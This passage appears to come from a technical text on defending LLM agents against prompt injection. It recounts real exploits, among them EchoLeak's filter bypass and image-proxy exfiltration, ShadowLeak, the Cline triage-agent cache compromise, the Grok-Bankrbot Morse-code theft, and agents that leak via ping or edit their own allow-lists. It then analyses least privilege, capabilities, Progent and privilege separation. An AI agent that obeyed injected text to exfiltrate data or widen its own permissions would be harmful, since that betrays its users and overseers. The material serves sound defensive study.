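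Microsoft had a second filter to prevent this, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, also lets a writer put a label in the text and the address further down, and the filter missed links in that form.

The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which the chat window fetches as soon as it displays an answer. The window could load images only from approved sites, which blocked the attacker's own server. But one approved site was a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received, so the researchers sent the request through that service.

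The attack path ran from the email to Copilot, then through the chat window and the Teams service to the attacker's server. Copilot only wrote text, and the chat window and the Teams service sent the data. Microsoft's safeguards examined the email's wording, the link's notation and the site's name, but none checked whether the outgoing URL contained the company's data, as OpenAI's Safe Url check does.

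Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June, reporting no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from a production system. That claim seems too strong, since Willison lists similar exploits against commercial products going back to April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave rather than by making the model harder to deceive.

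ShadowLeak, a related attack, used ChatGPT's Deep Research agent after a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. A diagram of only the employer's machines would omit the component that sent the data.

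### Sources and sinks that reviewers forget

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes eleven attacks on real agents and model-powered tools and identifies the security principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, which means keeping untrusted data from steering sensitive actions and secrets from reaching outsiders. The last column lists any other principles each attack violated.

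| Target | Where the attacker's text came in | How the harm got out | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (a separate attack from EchoLeak) | A message | A link with hidden data, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | A website | A tool that put the agent's files on a public web server | Least privilege |
| Devin again | A site such as GitHub | Shell commands, web visits and images | Least privilege |
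| ChatGPT's Mac app | A document or website, then stored memory | An invisible image | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | Text the agent read | The agent's own settings file | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded text file | A script that ran in the user's browser | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use a model | Text the tool processed | Control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
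| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue | Personal details pasted into a web page | None |
| Cursor, a code editor | A ticket in Jira, a task tracker | Leaked passwords and keys | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | A code file | The `ping` command | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer | A web page | A command pasted into the terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

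Information flow is at issue in all eleven cases, least privilege in six, complete mediation in four, tamper resistance in three and the human weak link in one. (These counts follow the explanation of each case. The paper's summary table classifies Cursor and Operator slightly differently.) The information flow count is of limited use because almost any prompt injection involves untrusted text steering an action. The six failures of least privilege are more useful to a designer because in those cases the agent held authority that the job didn't need. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so the proportions don't show how common each failure is in general.

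Several sources in the table are easy to overlook because they don't look like messages from strangers. In the attack on the Mac app, the attacker used a document or website to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's stored memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, long after the user had closed the original document. A reviewer who counts memory as the agent's own notes will miss this risk, because a note is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy text the agent was reading when it wrote it.

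Tool descriptions are another example. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it, so whoever writes the documentation can influence the agent before it calls the tool. Many agents now get both tools and their descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Add-ons and packaged "skills" also bring in outside instructions.

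People tend to forget sinks that seem too minor to need permission. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran `ping` without asking. To test whether another computer is reachable, `ping` first looks up the computer's name, which sends a query to a server controlled by whoever owns that name. If an attacker owns example.com and gets the agent to ping a name made up of a stolen key followed by example.com, the query sends the attacker the key.

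Writing to a file can also be a sink. An attacker could get Amp to edit its own settings and add to the list of commands it was allowed to run without approval. The edit itself did no damage, but it gave the agent more authority for its next action. To catch cases like this, a reviewer has to check how other components, including later runs of the same agent, will use each thing the agent writes.

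### Authority that passes through other components

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 the company set up another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit these, and the agent sorting them could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

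Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the sorting agent was permitted to read the company's code but not change it, and to write only to the list of issues. But the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that built new releases each night. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then add altered ones under the names that the nightly job used. The job would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

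Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. The company removed the agent within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program from npm also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads.

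Cline rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody took user data, but the same token could have published something far worse. Cline says an attacker could take the route through the cache, while grith.ai, in a blog post that LWN quotes, says definitely that the attacker got the token by planting instructions in an issue title. Either way, Cline's conclusion matches the rule about dropping privileges. It writes that letting a model run shell commands while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

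In May 2026 an attacker took money by getting one AI agent to instruct another. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot moves cryptocurrency on instructions from X accounts. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account therefore had a wallet.

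The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok turned it into an instruction to transfer funds, and Bankrbot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026) reports that the attacker later returned 80% of the money.

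The loss required both agents because Bankrbot could make payments and acted on instructions from Grok's account. A reviewer who listed only "posts replies on X" for Grok would have described its action correctly but missed that its replies could trigger payments.

The attacker may also have expanded Grok's authority before the attack. ThreatCluster reports that the attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked broader transfers, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker identified such a token already in the wallet. If the attacker added the token, an outsider could change what the wallet was permitted to do, and a system diagram made the week before would have been wrong. Reviewers should list who can grant a component new authority as well as the authority it has now.

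Deception can spread in the same way among agents that a single company runs. Suppose a coordinating agent sends *n* others to read one web page each and report back. Suppose also that every page contains an attack, each reader is deceived with probability *p*, and the coordinator acts on a false report with probability *q*. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With ten readers, a *p* of 0.5% and a coordinator that acts on every report, the chance is about 5%, ten times the risk from a single reader. If the coordinator acts on only one false report in ten, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Designers who work hard to reduce *p* may leave *q* close to 1, because a report from another agent in the same system looks like a message from a colleague. In the drawing, the report should count as text from whoever wrote the web page.

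### Two quick screening tests

A full drawing takes time, and two short tests can help a reviewer decide which agents need one first. Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data.

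An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out the data. Willison counts loading an image, or even showing the user a link to click, as external communication, so his test covers EchoLeak. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and propose changes that exposed that code to outsiders. Willison advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the trifecta entirely, because the makers can't protect them from the combination.

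The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files may pass the test if it has no way to send anything out, though an attacker could still use it to wipe a disk. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, widens the test to include such damage. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

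- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers any lasting effect, such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

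Meta's main example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to use to steal data. Its designer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove access to private data (B) by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict external communication and actions (C) by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through a task. It could browse the web with A and C, then permanently give up communication before it opens internal files. Any malicious text from the web would still be in its context, so the design is safe only if every channel for sending data out is blocked, including image loading.

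Meta modelled its rule partly on *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's developers added the rule to *Chromium Docs* in 2019, according to Willison (2025). It says that code should have no more than two of three properties, which are untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. An input is untrustworthy if the developers can't vouch for its source, or if its format is complicated enough that the code reading it is likely to contain mistakes. Unsafe languages include C and C++, in which a malformed input can corrupt a program's memory and may let an attacker take control. Code that decodes images from the web may therefore be written in C++ if it runs in a sandbox with few privileges, or may run with high privilege if it is written in a safe language such as Rust. Chrome's security team generally refuses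 new code that has all three properties.

A browser programmer can rewrite unsafe code in a safer language, but an agent's designer can't switch to a model that is immune to deception, because none is available. If a language model counts as the unsafe language, Chromium's rule lets an agent read untrusted text or hold high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is looser because it divides privilege into two kinds, access to sensitive systems or private data and the ability to change state or communicate externally, and lets an agent that reads untrusted text have one of them.

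Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it went beyond data theft, but objected that Meta was wrong to treat A and C together as safe. For example, an agent might read public comments and be able to edit a company's public help page. It holds no private data, but a scammer could get it to replace the support number with the scammer's own. Meta could reply that the help page is a sensitive system, which would give the agent property B as well. That may be right, but to reach that answer the reviewer has to think through what an attacker could do with the page, and the quick test is meant to save that work.

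The phrase "within a session" creates another gap. A new session clears the context window, but it may load memories or files that the agent wrote while reading untrusted text. ChatGPT's Mac app carried an attacker's instructions from one conversation to the next this way. A session that loads such memories or files already has property A, even if it never opens a web page. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it.

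Both tests can also mislead a reviewer who applies them to one component at a time. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, which summarises guidance from staff at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests that most of the risk disappears if no single component has all three parts of the trifecta. This is true only if the components can't pass an attacker's instructions to one another. Cline's sorting agent read untrusted text and could run commands, but its own permissions gave it no access to secrets, so it would have passed both tests. It could reach the publishing credentials through the shared cache, however, so a reviewer who counted those would have failed it on both.

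## Cutting the authority a deceived component holds

A reviewer who lists what a component can do will often find permissions it doesn't need. Removing them is usually the easiest fix. But even a component that needs all its permissions can use one on behalf of the wrong person. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records this way in about 1977.

### How a compiler destroyed the billing file

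Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, calls the account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The company wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
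3. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write files in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information.
5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

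The compiler had permission to write in SYSX and the user did not, which made the compiler a confused deputy. It worked as designed, and the operating system applied its rules correctly.

Hardy found a problem with every version of the obvious repair, which is to have the compiler check the file name first. The compiler can't refuse all files outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access to that directory, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the output code. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

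The code that wrote output files was correct until the programmers gave the compiler its licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it was not clear what they should have changed.

### Authority from two sources

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Its licence let it write the statistics file, STAT, and the user who ran it gave it permission to write the user's own files. It was meant to use the licence for STAT and the user's permission for the debugging output. But it could give the operating system only a file name, and the operating system would accept either authority for any name.

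Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. The system would then refuse a compiler that asked to open BILL on the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protecting too. The rules for opening a file had also been growing. When Hardy last wrote them out, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new clause that allowed something risked making a safe program unsafe.

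Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each user would supply one for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for it, and typing its name would not work because the compiler would no longer accept names. This would also protect STAT, which would remain exposed if the compiler were only barred from the other files in SYSX.

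Unix does something similar when a program opens a file. The operating system checks the program's permission and gives it a numbered handle, which the program can pass to another program. If Tymshare's users had needed to open the output file themselves and pass the compiler the handle, a user's attempt to open BILL would have failed before the compiler was involved.

The opposite arrangement is ambient authority, in which a program only has to name an object and an action, and the system searches all the program's permissions for one that fits. Most computers work this way. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two arrangements differ in how a program refers to an object. With access lists, a program can name things it has no right to use, while in a capability system the reference and the right are the same token. This difference doesn't appear in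 the grid of programs and objects that a reference monitor consults, where an access list stores a column (everyone who may use this file) and a set of capabilities stores a row (everything this program may use), so many people have thought the two differed only in bookkeeping.

Access lists also tend to grant permissions to whole user accounts, because administrators can't list every running program. Every program a user starts therefore gets the user's full permissions, whereas a capability system can give each running program its own. Miller and colleagues also argue that capabilities can be withdrawn, contrary to common belief. An owner can give out access to a go-between that forwards requests, and later switch off the go-between. This would suit a permission that should last for only one task.

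Hardy reported that capability-based operating systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He worked for Key Logic, which built such a system, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. The argument about the compiler doesn't depend on the size comparison.

### An agent with its user's whole login

A browser agent that works in its user's browser has ambient authority over every site where the user is logged in. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes an attack on ChatGPT Operator in which the user asked the agent to look into a GitHub issue. Text in the issue led the agent to an attacker's page, which sent it to the settings page of another site where the user was logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. If the agent had been logged in only to GitHub, the attack would have failed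 because the other site would have required a password.

People often share a whole login because they have no convenient way to share only some of the access it gives. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, gives the example of Bob, who can read one of Alice's files and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the access list. If she is away, Bob can wait, but he is more likely to give Carol his password. Similarly, someone who wants an agent to handle one errand on a website often has no convenient way to give it only the access it needs.

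Capabilities help less with an agent than with a compiler. The compiler's code always sends statistics to one token and debugging output to the other, and nothing a user types can change that. A language model chooses which tool to use at every step, and an attacker's text can influence the choice. An agent with one capability for the user's calendar and another for the payroll system can still be talked into using the second when the task concerns the first. This is why David C calls a model "inherently confusable". Capabilities do limit what a deceived model can reach. (CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by attaching them to individual pieces of data.)

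### Fixed credentials, task permissions and the privilege-drop rule

The simplest limit is a fixed, scoped credential, which is a login or access key that covers only part of what the user can do. Someone sets it up before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads can change it, as long as the agent can't edit its own settings. A reviewer can check it once, and it works equally well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

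Developers often give an agent more authority than its task needs because of the tools they choose. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), guidance from a software security non-profit, describes an agent that only needs to read documents but is given an extension that can also modify and delete them. In another example, a mail assistant needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker's email can then get the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. With a read-only credential, the assistant could not forward anything, even if the email deceived it.

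OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) welcomed, puts a fixed limit on ChatGPT's outgoing network requests, so an attacker has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI says that prompt injections can still reach the model and affect its answers.

A fixed credential has to cover every job the agent might get. A program that sorts bug reports needs few permissions, but a general assistant can need almost everything the user's login allows. An assistant that books travel on Monday and pays invoices on Friday would hold both permissions on Wednesday, when it reads a stranger's email.

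Permissions set per task avoid this, because the assistant can pay invoices only while it is working on one. But someone has to work out what each task needs. OpenAI leaves this to the user, and its documentation recommends enabling "only the connectors needed for the current task". Google's Gemini turns off some tools automatically under certain conditions, but a determined attacker can get around this with several layers of instructions.

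The privilege-drop rule that David C cites starts from the text instead of the task, and gives a model no more privileges than whoever wrote what it is reading. If the agent has read text from several people, it follows that it may do only what all of them, and its user, are allowed to do. Where the user's permissions are *U* and the authors' are *A₁*, *A₂* and so on, this is *U* ∩ *A₁* ∩ *A₂* ∩ …

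This rule depends only on who wrote the text, and the system can treat an unknown author as a stranger. It doesn't have to predict what the task will require or judge whether a message is malicious. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies a similar idea from Biba's older model of data integrity, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer authorise important actions.

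The rule is very strict if applied literally. A stranger can't reorganise the user's inbox, so an agent that has read a stranger's email couldn't move that email to a folder. The rule therefore suits agents that read a lot but take few actions, or actions serious enough to justify the inconvenience.

The email claiming that a supplier has changed banks shows why someone might accept that drawback. An agent with a fixed credential for payments can send the money to the thief. Limiting its permission to "pay this supplier's invoice" prevents this only if someone has fixed the account number in advance. Under the privilege-drop rule, the payment fails because whoever sent the email has no right to make payments from the company's account.

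### Issue 745

Permissions for a single task are harder to write than they seem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a developer who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site for managing software projects, and an issue is a discussion thread about a bug or a piece of work. The policy has to let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but it should deny access to everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session.

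Under this policy, a deceived agent could post a false or embarrassing comment in the developer's name. It could also post confidential information from earlier tasks, so it should start with an empty context. An attacker could do far more with the developer's whole login.

Enforcing such a policy is difficult because a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project without knowing what is on the screen. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the requests the browser sends to the website, and relies on the site's developers to describe what those requests mean.

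Suppose the developer then asks the agent to "summarize issue 745 for me". This task needs less authority than the first, since the agent only has to read the thread. However, the agent may already have read the thread while posting its comment, and outsiders may have written parts of it. If a model works out the new permissions from the whole conversation, those outsiders can influence them, for instance by claiming that a complete summary requires the contents of a private project.

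The system could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again from the developer's request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. It also prevents some useful work. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good assistant might summarise both, but permissions based only on the request would not include the second. If the policy allows the agent to follow any link in the thread, anyone who can post there can choose what it reads next.

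One reasonable compromise is to give an agent broader read access than write access. Reading an extra issue does little harm if the agent can only show its summary to the developer. But this works only if every way for data to leave is closed, including links and images in the summary, which EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot.

### Progent: a rule check at every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that sets permissions for each task and adjusts them as the agent works. An ordinary program sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to "alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it returns the reason to the agent so the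 agent can try another way.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, because nobody yet knows what is on the list.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The agent now needs to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message, so the policy has to grow.
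3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the policy shrinks to allow messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.
5. The agent posts its summary to Slack and finishes the job.

The growth in step 2 was legitimate, but an attacker would want to cause the same growth in step 4. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change to *P′* is a narrowing when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

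People write the general rules, which apply to every task and can't be overridden by the task rules. A company might use them to forbid payments to anyone not on its list of suppliers. A language model writes the rules for each task. It drafts the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text. After each tool call, it decides without looking at the result whether the rules might need to change, and reads the result only if it decides that they might.

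Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They varied how the system handled changes to the rules:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| All expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| All expansions refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

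The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Checking arguments seems to matter, because a simpler defence that removed whole tools before the agent started stopped fewer attacks and also blocked more legitimate work. (An independent re-test with a smaller model also found a large reduction.)

These results exclude two AgentDojo attacks that tried to steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. It also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, for example by making it give a false summary.

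### When a model writes the policy

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of permissions automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's verdict had no effect on the 1.0% figure. The rule-checker still blocked forbidden calls, but its rules came from a language model that had read the attacker's text. The low rate therefore shows that GPT-4o wrote good rules under those attacks. The guarantee that permissions can't grow unnoticed takes effect only if someone is prepared to refuse an expansion.

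The team also tried three attacks on the rule-writer, including one in which they told it to permit whatever the attacker's task required. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

The 0% figure also depends on the team's assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. Real reviewers often can't tell which address is malicious, though they would rarely be asked, since only 6% of rule changes were expansions.

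The 2.5% figure is less impressive but may be more useful to a cautious designer. In that set-up the model wrote its rules from the user's request and never changed them, so no outside text could affect them. The agent completed somewhat fewer tasks than it did when the rules could be updated. The protection also depends on the request being the user's own words, because a stranger's message pasted into it could influence the rules.

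*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of setting Progent's policies. People make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and a model that updates them may loosen a restriction by accident when a tool returns hostile text. A designer can reduce both problems by writing a few general rules by hand for the actions that could do serious harm, and letting a model set tighter limits within them. The worst-case harm then depends on the handwritten rules, which are few enough for someone to check. Shi and colleagues did not forbid any tools by hand in their main AgentDojo test, so that test doesn't show how much such rules would add.

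### Bernstein's objection

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Daniel J. Bernstein (2007) rejected the idea that cutting privileges makes a system more secure, calling the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and a distraction from better work. Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that delivers email, and in 1997 offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. Ten years later, nobody had claimed the money, and more than a million mail servers were running qmail.

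Bernstein's example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the internet addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the user's disk. But when someone found a bug in the code it used, an attacker could still take over the helper, send the browser to false addresses and steal the user's web connections, so the bug was a security hole despite the confinement.

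Bernstein judges a design by how much of its code is trusted, meaning that a fault in it could violate the user's security requirements. He argues that programmers should write fewer bugs, write less code, and arrange the rest so that as little of it as possible is trusted. In his view, removing a permission helps with none of these if the code can still do something the user would consider a disaster. He applied the same reasoning to qmail, which ran as several programs under separate accounts. An attacker who took over the program that sends outgoing mail could still have stolen or altered all of that mail. Bernstein concluded that the separation had achieved nothing and that qmail had been safe because it had very few bugs.

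*Qmail retrospective* (2025) replies that reducing the damage is worthwhile even though the bug still needs fixing, because a shop would much rather have its website crash than lose its customers' names, addresses and card details. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the paper it reviews, accepts Bernstein's overall argument but doubts his claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to security.

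Later events gave both sides some support. In his paper, Bernstein says that the closest qmail came to a security hole was an overflow, reported by Georgi Guninski, that a memory limit had made harmless. The security company Qualys later re-examined three flaws that Guninski had published in 2005. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports that the usual installations limited the memory of the program that receives mail, but not of the program that delivers it to users. Through the second program, an attacker could run commands as almost any user except root, the administrator account with full control of the system.

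Denying the attacker root did little for the users whose files were exposed, which is the point Bernstein makes about the Netscape helper. But relying on having few bugs had also failed, and a memory limit on the delivery program would have prevented the attack. Bernstein had recommended such a limit for every qmail service and, according to Qualys, blamed the operating system's startup scripts. A memory limit restricts what a program may use, so this defence of qmail relies on the kind of measure that the paper dismisses.

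The objection is weaker still for language models. Bernstein could hope to remove nearly all the bugs from a small program, but nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to be deceived. That leaves the advice to reduce the amount of trusted code, which Bernstein does through a severe form of least privilege. In the paper's example, a program that decompresses a picture runs in a sandbox where it can only read the picture, write the result and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes complete control of the program can make it produce any picture, but could already do that by sending a different one.

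Bernstein's test is therefore a useful check on any cut in authority. After removing a permission, a designer should ask whether an attacker who controlled the component could still do something unacceptable. A mail agent that can't access the disk but can still forward the inbox fails the test, as the Netscape helper did. The agent that can only comment on issue 745 passes if the developer can tolerate a false comment and the agent has no confidential information.

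The picture converter passes easily because everything it reads comes from one source, and it does no harm if that source's author controls the result. A mail agent reads messages from many people, and Bernstein pointed out that an operating system does nothing to stop one message inside a mail program from stealing or corrupting another. A stranger's message can still affect what the agent does with everyone else's messages, even if the agent has few permissions outside the inbox.

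## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A mail agent has to read strangers' messages and also send and file mail. Even if it has only the permissions it needs, a stranger's message could trick it into misusing them. But a designer can split the agent in two, so that one part reads the messages and the other holds the permissions. Engineers call this privilege separation, which is different from Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, where one action needs two keys. Engineers built privilege separation into a login program and a web browser years before anyone tried it with language models, and they measured how much it helped.

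### OpenSSH and Chromium

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Its server has to accept data from anyone who connects, including people who haven't logged in yet. The server also used to keep root access throughout each connection, because it needed root for jobs such as opening a terminal. A mistake in the code that handled incoming data could therefore give a stranger full control of the machine.

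In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the server into two processes. A monitor keeps root access, while an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the unprivileged process runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. When an operation requires root, the unprivileged process sends the monitor a request.

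The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and it shuts down if it receives any other request. Early on, for example, the unprivileged process can't request a password check because it hasn't yet set up an encrypted connection. The monitor also never hands over the server's private key. When the unprivileged process needs a signature made with that key to prove the server's identity, it sends the monitor the data to sign and gets back only the signature, so an attacker who took over the process could not steal the key.

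After the split, 67.7% of the code ran without special privilege, or 75% excluding outside libraries. If mistakes are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, though Provos and colleagues treat this as a rough estimate. Their review of real flaws is stronger evidence, because the split would have contained all five security holes they discuss. Each hole could have given an attacker root access, and nobody knew about some of them when the split was built. Users would hardly have noticed the change, since an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

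Chromium applies the same idea to web pages, as Barth, Jackson and Reis describe in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. A rendering engine turns a page's code into a picture inside a sandbox that keeps the engine away from the user's files. A separate part, the browser kernel, handles files, passwords and the network. When the kernel downloads even a website's small icon, it sends the icon to the rendering engine for decoding and gets back a plain bitmap that it can copy to the screen.

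Barth and colleagues estimated the benefit by working out where the flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 would have fallen in Chromium. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70.4%) would have been inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the team couldn't classify the other five. Eight of the 11 came from poorly checked requests to the operating system. A bigger sandbox would not have helped with those, because some part of the browser has to make such requests.

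The sandbox protected the user's files but did not protect websites from one another. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could read the cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser. Barth and colleagues accepted this because a stricter separation would have broken existing websites. Chrome's engineers tightened the separation about ten years later. *Site Isolation* (Oskov and Reis, 2019) describes how they gave separate rendering processes to a hostile page and the user's webmail, which could previously share one.

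### Biba's rules and labels that travel with data

The browser kernel can copy a bitmap to the screen without interpreting the image. An agent is harder to divide because the part that acts often needs information from the part that reads, such as a date or an address. The designer therefore needs a rule for when the acting part can safely use that information.

Kenneth Biba published two such rules in 1977, in work on US military computers. Every program and piece of data gets an integrity level, which reflects how far it can be trusted.

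- A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, unless its own level drops to match.
- A program may not change anything more trustworthy than itself.

A program *s* has level *I*(*s*), and a piece of data *o* has level *I*(*o*). After the program reads the data, the program's level becomes min(*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)), and it may change *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*). Data can therefore flow only to places at the same level or lower, however many programs handle it on the way. If a company puts its payment list at a higher level than strangers' emails, no chain of programs that obey the rules can carry a false account number from an email to the list.

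A program's level can fall but never rise, so a program that reads one untrustworthy file may lose the right to change files it needs for its work. The only remedy is to restart it. An agent under the privilege-drop rule has the same problem once it reads a stranger's email.

Information-flow control eases this by labelling individual pieces of data instead of the whole program. When a program combines two values, the result gets the lower of their integrity levels. For secrecy, the result may go only to people allowed to read both. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of the two. The system checks the labels just before each action. A program that has read a stranger's email can still send a reminder to an address the user typed, because that address keeps its original label.

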